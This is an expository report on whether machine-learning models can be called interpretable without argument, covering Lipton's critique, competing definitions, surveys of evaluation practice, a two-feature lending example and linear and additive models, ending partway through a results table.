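# Can a model be called interpretable by assertion, and do interpretability techniques share any property?

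## What people mean by an interpretable model

In machine learning, a model is interpretable when people can understand how it works or why it gave a particular answer. Researchers agree on little beyond that. They have applied the word to short formulas, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, coloured maps laid over photographs, and sentences written by a second program. They want interpretability for many reasons, from catching racial bias to finding the causes of a disease. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton sorted these reasons and techniques into a scheme in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016, revised 2018), and most of the vocabulary below comes from it.

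### Models, features and accuracy

Most of the argument concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a lender has records of ten thousand old loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, debts, and years in the current job. It also shows whether the loan was repaid. A training procedure starts with a function that predicts the outcome from the features, and adjusts numbers inside it, called parameters, until its predictions closely match the recorded outcomes. The finished function is the model.

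*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) writes a model as f_θ(x), a fixed function f with parameters θ applied to a measurement x. On this account, Newton's law of gravity is also a model, and machine-learned models differ from it mainly in size.

To judge the model, the lender sets some records aside before training and counts how often the model predicts their outcomes correctly. This held-out accuracy can be high even when the model has learned the wrong rule. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a photograph collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on it may label every orange object a basketball. Testing the model on held-out photographs from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, because basketballs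 are the only orange objects in those photographs too.

### Why anyone asks for more than accuracy

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations because the training objective differs from their real goal. Training minimises an error computed only from predictions and true outcomes, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something the error leaves out. For example, a company wants a hiring model to find productive people legally and ethically, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. If somebody did, the company could add it to the training objective and would have much less need for an interpretation.

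Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give much the same diagnosis, which they call "incompleteness" and distinguish from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure where a missile is can still quantify the doubt, but a lender who wants a "fair" model for approving loans may be unable to define fairness at all. Their account also implies that many systems need no interpretation, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works.

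Lipton found five aims in the literature: trust, causal insight, transfer to new settings, information and fair decisions.

Trust is especially hard to define. If it means confidence that the model will predict well, a sufficiently accurate model already meets that standard and interpretability adds nothing. It might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, which a person can do for no useful reason. Or it could mean willingness to hand over control, in which case both the number of errors and where they occur matter. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err is no worse than relying on people, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs human supervision.

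A scientist wants to learn about causes from a model that links smoking to lung cancer. But training finds only associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both associated variables, so the scientist can get at most a hypothesis to test.

Transfer matters when people use a model in conditions that differ from those in its training data. Shops add products and customers change their tastes. Some people also respond to the model itself. For example, a borrower can improve a debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing their spending.

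The argument that a model should give information beyond its answer rests on an analogy. A doctoral student asks an advisor where to submit a paper, and the advisor only names a conference. The answer may be right, but the student cannot combine it with anything she knows. A doctor who gets only a diagnosis from a model has the same problem, and might find a few similar past cases more useful.

The last item on the list is fair decisions. A model that predicts who will reoffend can be highly accurate and still discriminate by race. Lipton also pointed to European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions. An explanation that lets them do so must contain claims that could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

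A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, fitted to data on 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The model's form lets a reader see what each feature adds to the predicted risk. Having asthma lowers it, probably because doctors treated asthmatic patients sooner and more aggressively, and the treatment worked.

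If the aim is to learn how patients fare under the care they actually get, the asthma effect is a true finding and belongs in the model. Caruana (2022), who had worked on the original pneumonia study, called the model a good one for health insurers in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, asthmatic patients would score as low-risk and might lose the care that made them low-risk. For this use, Wang and colleagues, whose team included a physician, deleted the asthma effect, so that the edited model gives these patients an average risk. They regarded this as a cautious change, since one could argue that the risk should be above average.

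Both the insurer and the hospital need to see the asthma effect, but the insurer needs the model to keep it, while the hospital needs it removed. Held-out accuracy can't determine whether to keep the effect, because the held-out patients received the same care as the rest, so a model that keeps it scores better. The effect also doesn't give causal insight on its own, because it combines the effects of the disease and the treatment.

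### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the techniques themselves by the question they answer. Some address how the model works, and this is transparency. Others address what else a person can learn from the model once training is over, and these are post-hoc explanations. (The line is not sharp, as Lipton admits: some after-the-fact analyses try to find out what particular parameters do.)

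Transparency comes in three kinds. The strictest is simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human patience varies only within limits. Simulatability can be judged by the size of the model or by the work that one prediction takes. A decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features, can have thousands of branches while any single case passes through only ten of them.

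A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model isn't decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or too heavily processed to describe. The enormous tree in the last paragraph can be decomposable even though it is far too big for anyone to take in whole.

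Algorithmic transparency means that we can prove how a model's training procedure behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Lipton wrote that no one could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple calculations, would work on a new problem.

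A post-hoc explanation draws information from a finished model and need not show how the model works. Lipton lists four common forms:

- Text. A second model produces sentences about the first one's decisions. In one system that Lipton describes, the second model learned from explanations that human players had given of their own moves in a game.
- Pictures. A program might draw a map in which cases that the model represents similarly lie close together, or alter an image until some part of a network responds strongly to it.
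- Local explanations. These cover one prediction, or the neighbourhood of one input. Many are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its part in the prediction. Another approach fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original, either near one input or everywhere.
- Examples. The user sees the past cases that lie closest to the present one in the model's internal representation: this tumour counts as malignant because it resembles those.

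People can give post-hoc explanations of their decisions, but human decision-making has none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the workings of a loan officer's brain, assign a plain meaning to each cell in it, or prove what a given course of training will produce. Yet the officer can tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan, and people usually accept that this makes the decision intelligible. Lipton observes that the process that reaches the decision may be separate from the one that produces the reasons. So a person who calls human decisions interpretable because people give reasons cannot also insist that a model is interpretable only if its workings are open to view.

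People's after-the-fact reasons can misrepresent how they made a decision, so accepting such reasons from people doesn't show that they are good enough for models. In Lipton's own example, admissions officers credited their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality, but according to journalists and social scientists, these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such reasons lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes how the decision was made or, for a model, what it computes.

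A surrogate can match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions out of explicit rules, some of which used race and gender. They then built a surrogate that imitated its predictions using features that seem acceptable, such as previous jail time, instead of race and gender. This is possible because features are correlated, so a combination of permitted features can substitute for a forbidden one. They proved that a surrogate can mislead in this way even if it matches the model on every prediction. In their study of people from law and criminal justice, participants who saw the surrogate were 9.8 times more likely to trust the bail model than those who saw its actual rules.

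### A lender with two features

A very small model makes it easier to compare techniques. A lender looks at two features. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant cannot. The lender approves anyone who has either:

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

The formula adds the two features and caps the sum at 1. An output of 1 means approval.

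| High income (x1) | Guarantor (x2) | x1 + x2 | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Approve |

This model is about as transparent as a model can be by Lipton's standards. Anyone can work through it in seconds, and each part has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, since the lender wrote the rule by hand and trained nothing. But the applicant in the last row may still ask why the lender approved the loan. Either the high income or the guarantor would have been enough, so neither made a difference by itself, although the lender would have refused an applicant with neither.

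Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this function, without the loan, as a test case for methods that explain neural networks. Their tiny network computes it in the equivalent form 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The puzzle is older than machine learning. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, calls the pattern "multiple sufficient causes", meaning that an event could come about in several ways, any one of which is enough.

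The same four rows can be written as a capped sum, a network or a rule ("if the income is high, approve; otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve; otherwise refuse"). Later sections apply different techniques to this function, and readers can check any explanation against the table.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others contrast them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* equates them. Doshi-Velez and Kim come close to doing so, since they define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or put it in terms they can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) contrasts the terms in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.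 In Rudin's usage, to "explain" a black box is to fit a second model to it afterwards, and she wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use an interpretable model from the start. She also holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field.

Gambhir and colleagues draw the distinction differently, using interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its scientific content. A physicist might work out what a layer of a network responds to (interpretable) but be unable to connect it with any known physics (not explainable). They think that, in general, a model can't be explainable without being interpretable, since one has to find something in a model before relating it to anything.

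Nearly a decade of such proposals has not produced a standard. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that an explainable model must first be interpretable, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words are interchangeable. A similar split appears in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with fifteen specialists in companies and universities, too few to represent the field. Seven said the terms were interchangeable and the others drew a clear distinction. Ten of the fifteen tied interpretability to a model's inner workings.

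This report uses "interpretable" to cover both of Lipton's notions. Where the difference matters, it calls a model "transparent" if a person can understand how it works, and calls anything extracted from the model afterwards a "post-hoc explanation". It uses "explainable" only where an author does. A "bare claim" is a statement that a model or method is interpretable, made without a definition or evidence. In 2016, Lipton objected to the number of bare claims in print.

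## Whether a claim of interpretability needs an argument

Lipton began arguing against unsupported claims of interpretability in 2015, as a doctoral student, with *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an article on the data science website KDnuggets. It disputed one such claim, the popular belief that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. Lipton started by observing that anyone can measure a model's accuracy, however opaque the model is, but people call only some accurate models interpretable. So they must mean something other than accuracy by the word, and a good accuracy score is no evidence that a model is interpretable.

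Deciding what would count as evidence of interpretability is harder. Lipton imagined a model that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. One person might call it interpretable because a program can state its main reasons in a sentence, such as high sugar intake and a large body mass index. But if a million features each contribute a little, a sentence about the top few will misdescribe the model. Another person might call it interpretable because mathematicians understand the training procedure. In Lipton's experience, people outside the field rarely mean that when they ask for interpretability. The post advised readers to ask, in each case, why anyone wants interpretability, which notion of it applies, which techniques might provide it and what they would sacrifice for it.

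### The argument, step by step

In 2016 Lipton turned these doubts into a general argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and restated it in the 2018 version. It runs as follows:

1. Authors present models and methods as interpretable, but few say what the word means.
2. Either everybody agrees on a definition that nobody has bothered to write down, or the term is ill-defined.
3. The aims that authors give for interpretability, and the techniques they offer, differ widely and sometimes conflict.
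4. So the term is ill-defined, and covers several distinct ideas.
5. So anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition. If the claim concerns transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If it concerns post-hoc explanation, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

Lipton wrote that if the term "interpretability" is ill-defined, claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". Such claims read like findings, but nobody could name an observation that would count against them.

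The third step originally rested on Lipton's reading of the literature, not on a count. Definitions written since then support it better, because they disagree. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, compare two of them. Gilpin and colleagues require that people can understand a system's operations. Murdoch and colleagues require that people can extract relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or the model has learned. A doctor who finds out, by trying many inputs, that a model's risk score rises with blood pressure has met Murdoch and colleagues' requirement but may be far from understanding how the model operates.

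The third step supports the fourth less well than it seems to, because people can differ in their aims and methods and still share an unwritten definition. Surgeons and cooks want sharp knives for different purposes and sharpen them in different ways, but they agree on what "sharp" means. The stronger evidence against a shared definition of interpretability is that its standards conflict. As the loan officer's case showed, the same decisions count as interpretable by the standard of post-hoc explanation but not by any standard of transparency, and a single agreed definition could not give both verdicts.

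The second step also leaves out the possibility that a word has several clear meanings, as "bank" does. Lipton's own conclusion, that interpretability is several distinct ideas, fits this possibility at least as well as it fits "ill-defined". If the word does have several clear meanings, authors only need to say which one they intend.

A claim of interpretability needs evidence whether or not people agree on a definition. If everyone agreed on one, authors could leave it out, as they usually do for accuracy. They would still have to show that their model met it, just as they still report an accuracy score. So an opponent who rejects the dilemma in step 2 avoids, at most, having to give a definition.

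### "The doctor just won't accept that"

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) asks why researchers keep claiming interpretability without arguing for it. It opens with a speech by an imaginary researcher who works with hospitals. The researcher can train a neural network to recognise cancer, but says no doctor will accept a diagnosis just because a network produced it. The researcher concludes that doctors need interpretable models because they want to know the reason for a diagnosis.

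Lipton thought the discomfort behind such speeches was justified but that they were a poor basis for a field of research, because they leave out what the doctor would accept, which few researchers had asked. Some demands may also be impossible to meet. No technique for explaining a supervised model will satisfy people who want proof that a lending model knows what a loan is. Anyone offering an interpretable model therefore has to find out what people want from it and whether that kind of model could provide it. In Lipton's account, researchers had skipped both steps and built techniques, sometimes with an appealing picture as their only proof that a model was interpretable.

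Engineers in other fields can work in this kind of isolation. For example, they can build a program that separates ripe fruit from unripe without learning much about the fruit trade, because they and the people in the trade already agree on what the program has to do. People don't agree on what an explanation has to do, so engineers have to talk to those who will use it.

The 2017 paper also responded to critics who dismiss the subject because human decisions are not interpretable either. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected that to lead to a trip to California. People who say that humans cannot explain their actions still ask one another for explanations. Lipton then compared a person with a linear model. The linear model is simple, but getting verbal reasons from it requires a post-hoc technique, and it doesn't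 identify which processes in the world its predictions depend on. A person is nearly the opposite in these respects. The question of which one is "interpretable" has no answer until somebody defines the word, and Lipton thought that enthusiasts and critics were both arguing without a definition.

Lipton also blamed incentives, because researchers build careers on technical work and machine-learning conferences would publish a supposedly interpretable algorithm but seldom a paper about the basis for such claims. This has changed at one of the largest conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which published *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). Its ten authors, who include Rudin and Lakkaraju, argue that the field has developed methods before settling what they are for. Their checklist for papers includes the fault "axiomatic claims with no evidence",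 which is close to Lipton's wording of ten years earlier.

### Rewriting a bare claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest asking whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. Nothing could refute "Our credit model is interpretable," an invented example of a familiar kind of claim. There are several ways to rewrite it so that an experiment could, and each would require a different kind of evidence.

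| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| With one printed page, a loan officer can work out the model's decision on any application within two minutes. | Officers do this for a sample of applications. | Many officers run out of time or get the decision wrong. |
| Training on the same records always produces the same model. | A mathematical proof | Two training runs that end in different models |
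| For each refused applicant, the method finds the smallest change that would make the model approve. | Running the changed applications through the model | A smaller change that also leads to approval |
| Refused applicants who get this advice succeed more often when they reapply. | A trial that compares them with applicants who get only the refusal | No difference between the groups |

The first two claims concern transparency (simulatability and algorithmic transparency), and the other two concern post-hoc explanation. The third is modelled on counterfactual explanations, which Moshkovitz and colleagues single out as having an exact objective.

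The small lending model from the previous section, f = min(1, x1 + x2), shows how the third check works. The lender refuses only the applicant who has neither a high income nor a guarantor. The table shows that changing either feature is enough for approval, so there are two smallest changes, and a correct method may report either. A method that returned both changes together would fail the check.

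Advice can pass this test and still be useless to an applicant who has no way to raise their income and nobody to ask for a guarantee. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same point about explanations that correctly describe a model but tell people to change their age or race. Usefulness is the separate claim in the last row, and running applications through the model can't establish it.

The right kind of evidence therefore depends on the definition of interpretability. A study with volunteers adds nothing to a proof that training always reaches the same solution, but a claim that applicants benefit has to be tested with people. The claim that a person can work through the four-row lending model needs no separate study, because a model that small can be printed in full and any reader can work through it.

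### How often papers supply the evidence

Lipton gave no figures for how common bare claims were, but others have since counted related things. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers, most from 2023 and 2024, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers that applied a model to a practical problem, added post-hoc explanations and called the model explainable. Suh and colleagues also report the results of a survey of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues (2023).

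| Count | Papers | What the counters looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable or interpretable AI | A study with people | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of these that mention human testing or feedback | A study with people | 54% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading conferences | An evaluation with users | 1 in 5 |
| Nauta and colleagues | The same 300 | Nothing but anecdotal evidence | 1 in 3 |
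| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from leading conferences | A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same 617 | A formal definition of the objective | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same 617 | A user study | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same 617 | A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| Mainali and Weber | 187 applications of "explainable" models | Any evaluation of the explanations | 19% |

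The 0.7% figure in the table is easy to misread. Suh and colleagues found their 18,254 papers by searching for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They then ran a narrower search to find the papers that had tested anything on people, using words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". This returned 253 papers, and they discarded 16 as off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237. They found a study with people in 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, and none in the other 109.

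Both searches covered only titles and abstracts, so a paper that described its experiment with volunteers only in the body was never scored, yet it still counts among the 18,254. The search terms that Suh and colleagues print for the second search do not include the word "study", so that search would also miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine in ten of the relevant papers, the true share would be only 7%. But Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11%, and Nauta and colleagues about 20%. Those surveys covered leading conferences, where standards may be higher, so they don't settle the share for the whole literature, but they make a share of about one in ten more believable than one in 140.

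The 54% is worse than it looks, because the search selected papers whose titles or abstracts used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and almost half of them had still tested nothing on people. Some had only compared the model's output with labels that people had supplied earlier, and others had only used data from people in training. The studies that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

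Suh and colleagues also scored papers zero if their authors said the model was explainable by design and so needed no experiment with people. This standard is stricter than Lipton's, which allows authors to show transparency directly. Printing a short list of rules does so, at least in part. Suh and colleagues reply that an explanation is like a signal, and the sender has to check with the receiver to know whether it arrived. They cite earlier work in which experts were far too confident that they understood methods they had helped to design.

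Which side is right depends on what the claim means. "Explainable by design" could mean that each part of the model has a plain meaning, which an author can show by listing the meanings. It could also mean that the intended users will understand the model, which is a prediction that may turn out to be false. This affects much of the field, because about half of the 617 conference papers claim mainly to study models that are interpretable by construction. Suh and colleagues accept one exception. When researchers use a model to discover a scientific principle, a wider test of whether people understand the model is probably unnecessary, because experts can check the principle directly.

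Lipton's first step is about definitions, so the most relevant figure is the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found, though it is rough. To check their language model, they drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22, or 88%, but with so few pairs the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The pairs were also spread over twenty questions, so the check provides almost no information about the model's accuracy on any single question. If the model is wrong one time in eight, its mistakes could account for most of an 11% result, or it could have missed a similar number of definitions. The share was fairly steady across conferences, between 7% and 16%, but a model that misreads papers consistently would also produce steady numbers.

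The question was whether a paper claims to contain a formal mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails. Lipton asked only for a specific definition, and "an officer can work out the decision in two minutes" is specific without being mathematical. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. So some of the other 89% of papers may define their terms well enough in words, but nobody has counted how many.

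Mainali and Weber come closest to counting bare claims. They searched for papers from 2016 to 2022 that used SHAP or LIME, two popular programs for feature attribution, and they accepted almost anything as an evaluation, including a case study. Even so, 152 of the 187 papers had none. Their figures also show where the problem is concentrated. Of the 49 papers that proposed an explanation method of their own, 16 evaluated it, which is about a third. Of the 138 that took SHAP or LIME off the shelf, 19 did, or 14%. It seems that many people who apply a known tool take its reputation as proof that it works on their problem. (The sample leaves out papers behind a paywall, and one person did the reading.)

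These results are consistent with the finding that 56% of conference papers claim to test faithfulness. People who write for those conferences mostly invent methods, and reviewers expect experiments, whereas Mainali and Weber looked at people who use the methods, for example in medicine. Lipton's complaint therefore applies best to definitions, which seem rare everywhere, and to applied work, where most authors offer no test. It is less fair to researchers who develop methods, since more than half of their papers report some evidence. However, a test of faithfulness can't show that an explanation helps anybody.

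The complaint now also applies to chain of thought, the series of reasoning steps that a language model can write out before it answers. These steps look like an account of how the model reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected the 1,000 most recent papers on chain of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025. They found that 244 built a system or dataset around such reasoning and treated the reasoning as making it interpretable. The share was higher in fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on self-driving vehicles. It showed no clear decline over the period, although published evidence against the practice dates back to 2023.

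Barez and colleagues also relied on a language model, GPT-4o, which received only the few passages of each paper that best matched the question. They began their instructions by stating that chains of thought are not interpretable and that some papers "still" say they are, which may have biased the model toward finding such claims. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with the model on 83% and put its false-positive rate at only 5%. The count of 244 is therefore probably about right or somewhat low.

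Tests of the reasoning itself give little support to those 244 papers. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each written step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They found that other language models reading the text could only partly pick out the steps that mattered, and did especially badly when the answer was correct.

### Whether to give up the word

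Lipton wants authors to choose a definition. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that this will not work, because "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Suppose a researcher defines a model as interpretable if it has at most ten rules. To judge whether this is a good definition, one would have to compare it with an adequate account of interpretability. There is no such account, so even if the model meets the definition, the researcher cannot show that this makes it interpretable.

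This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say without qualification that a model is interpretable, but less of a problem for the rewritten claims in the table above. An officer either can or cannot work out the decision in two minutes, and a lender may care about that whether or not it counts as interpretability. Lipton had already made a similar point in 2017, writing that researchers must move past the word and decide which definitions matter.

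They differ more over what to do next. Krishnan holds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often pursue these ends directly. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem confuses one possible solution with the problem and overlooks other solutions. For example, the bail model that Lakkaraju and Bastani built used race, and the surrogate that explained it concealed this. Anyone able to run the model could have changed only the race in a defendant's record and checked whether the decision changed. That test doesn't require interpreting the model, so a misleading explanation can't affect the result.

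Science may offer similar cases. Beisbart and Räz discuss a neural network that identifies melanoma, an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the disease is the main limit on what scientists can learn from it, and that their limited understanding of the network matters less. If that is right, researchers who want to understand melanoma would often do better to gather such evidence than to study the network.

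Beisbart and Räz nevertheless think that Krishnan gives up on interpretability too quickly, and they offer two replies. The first is that interpretability may be valuable in itself. They don't press this point, and their own discussion gives a reason to doubt it. Understanding is often counted among the ultimate goals of science, but scientists want to understand phenomena they find worth studying, and an arbitrary lending model may not be one of them.

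Their other reply is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, "as is money in daily life". Nobody should want money for its own sake, but it would be odd to advise people to stop earning it and pursue food and housing directly. Money is useful because it serves many ends, including some its owner has not thought of yet.

The pneumonia model from the previous section suggests that this can be true of transparency. Because doctors could read the model, they could notice that asthma, a lung disease, made pneumonia look safer, and this finding was useful to both the insurer and the hospital. If the developers had instead listed their goals and written a direct test for each, they might well have missed the effect, since few people would have thought to check for it.

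The comparison with money is limited because a banknote is worth the same in every shop, while an explanation that serves one purpose can fail at another. A physicist may learn a great deal from an analysis that is useless to a refused applicant. The reply therefore works better for transparent models, which people can examine with new questions in mind, than for a post-hoc explanation that answers only one question. It also does not excuse unsupported claims. If interpretability is valuable because it serves many ends, an author who claims it should be able to name at least one of them and show that the model serves it. Beisbart and Räz themselves recommend that philosophers describe more precisely which ends interpretability serves and how those ends are related.

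### Whether methods can come first

Another objection is that definitions would be good to have, but researchers should not wait for them. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three forms of this objection.

Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean goals and tests for judging any method, including ones not yet invented, rather than theorems about existing methods. This is their reply to some who say the field is too young for foundations. On that view, if many of today's methods are broken or misleading, a theory built on them would be wasted effort, and researchers should discard the failures and try something new. The reply seems right, and the objection itself depends on having such goals and tests, because no one can tell which methods are broken without some idea of what a working one would do.

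Others say that practitioners need help now, and that an imperfect tool can be useful long before there is a theory behind it. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't deny this or ask anyone to stop developing methods, but they argue that sound principles would bring larger and more lasting gains than a series of small adjustments. They offer little evidence for this prediction. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners supports both sides. About three-quarters said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44% said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

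The third form appeals to history. In deep learning, engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked years before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. The argument is that a shared understanding of interpretability may also grow out of many improvised methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since everyone could see predictions become more accurate on shared benchmarks. Research on explanations has no such signal, so they expect more improvised methods to add to the confusion.

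The comparison confuses a theory of why methods work with a standard for judging whether they work. Deep learning lacked the theory but had a standard from the start. Everyone accepted that a network was better than its rivals if it labelled more held-out photographs correctly, even if its designers could not explain its success. Lipton asks only for a standard of this kind. Someone who invents an explanation method need not know why it works, but has to say what it is supposed to achieve and let others check. The success of deep learning therefore gives no support to explanation methods that lack such a standard.

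Benchmarks can also develop through practice, and it would be unreasonable to expect the first paper on a new technique to include a perfect one. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this by letting researchers start anywhere, for instance from a practical need or a property they want explanations to have. They also aim their criticism mainly at people who promise that a method will be useful to somebody, not at those who study the inside of a network mainly for scientific understanding. These researchers may explore without a user in mind, but once they offer the same technique to a hospital or a bank as a way to find out why a model fails, they have made a promise that others can test.

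## Linear and additive models

The claim that linear models are interpretable is so familiar that authors often make it in passing. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, quotes a standard textbook on which such models often give "an adequate and interpretable description of how the inputs affect the output". A linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

Here each w is the fixed weight of a feature x, and b is a constant. For example, one model of apartment prices in New York adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It predicts a price of $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet.

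Räz collects the properties that might justify the textbook's claim. Each weight has a plain meaning because it sets how strongly its feature counts. The model is also additive, so what a bathroom adds to the price doesn't depend on the floor area. And a feature has the same effect everywhere, so a third bathroom adds as much as a second. Only linear functions have this last property, so anyone who knows how the model behaves near one apartment knows how it behaves for all of them. Räz also mentions that the graph of a linear model is a flat surface, but nobody can draw that surface for four or more features, and it would be odd to call such a model uninterpretable for that reason.

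A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

A second bathroom can now add more than a third one does, but the amount it adds still doesn't depend on the floor area. The pneumonia model described earlier is this kind of model. Recent papers treat the curves as enough to make the model interpretable. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) calls such models "highly interpretable" because one can plot each feature's contribution separately, and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives nearly the same reason.

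Additivity is a strong restriction, and even the four-row lending model, f = min(1, x1 + x2), violates it. A guarantor adds 1 to the output for an applicant with a low income and nothing for one with a high income. If all four rows count equally, the closest additive model is 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is off by 0.25 on every row. Adding a term for the two features together can fix this, giving x1 + x2 − x1x2, but readers then need to know an applicant's income to work out the effect of a guarantor.

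The other repair is to compute the score x1 + x2 and approve anyone who reaches 1. This reproduces the table exactly, and the score is linear, but the weights now describe the score rather than the decision. For the applicant who has both, the guarantor adds a point to the score but doesn't change the outcome. The same is true of many additive models that predict a yes or a no. They turn a score into a probability and then into a decision, and a reader can break down only the score one feature at a time.

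### Testing the claim against three kinds of transparency

Simulatability depends on the number of features. A person can work through the two-feature price model in a reasonable time, but not a linear model with a hundred thousand features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concluded that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model of that size. Some training procedures reduce the number of features a model uses by pushing most of the weights to zero. Räz replies that more inputs make any kind of model harder to grasp, not just linear ones. That is true, but it also means that anyone claiming simulatability has to report how many features the model uses, and can't rely on its being linear.

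Decomposability requires meaningful features. Linear models often need elaborate data preparation to compete with neural networks, and Lipton cites a study of clinical records in which they came close only with heavily hand-engineered features. A weight of 0.3 on blood pressure is easy to understand. If the feature is instead the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages, the reader can tell how the model uses it but not what it represents. Deep networks have the opposite problem, because their inputs are often recognisable raw measurements but their parameters have no obvious meaning.

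Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Lipton's claim that training provably reaches a unique solution holds for the usual methods, except when two features are identical. In that case, a model that gives them weights 3 and 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives them weights 1 and 2, so there is no unique solution unless the training procedure includes an extra rule for choosing between them.

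Curves make this problem worse, because it arises even when one feature only resembles some function of the others. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how much this can matter. They generated data in which the outcome depends directly on three features, X1, X5 and X6, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They made X5 almost exactly the square of another feature, X3. Then they trained additive models, with small neural networks as the curves, on different sets of features.

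| Features that the model could use | Typical error on new data |
|---|---|
| All | 0.521 |
| X1, X5, X6 (the direct ones) | 0.528 |
| X1, X3, X6 | 0.539 |

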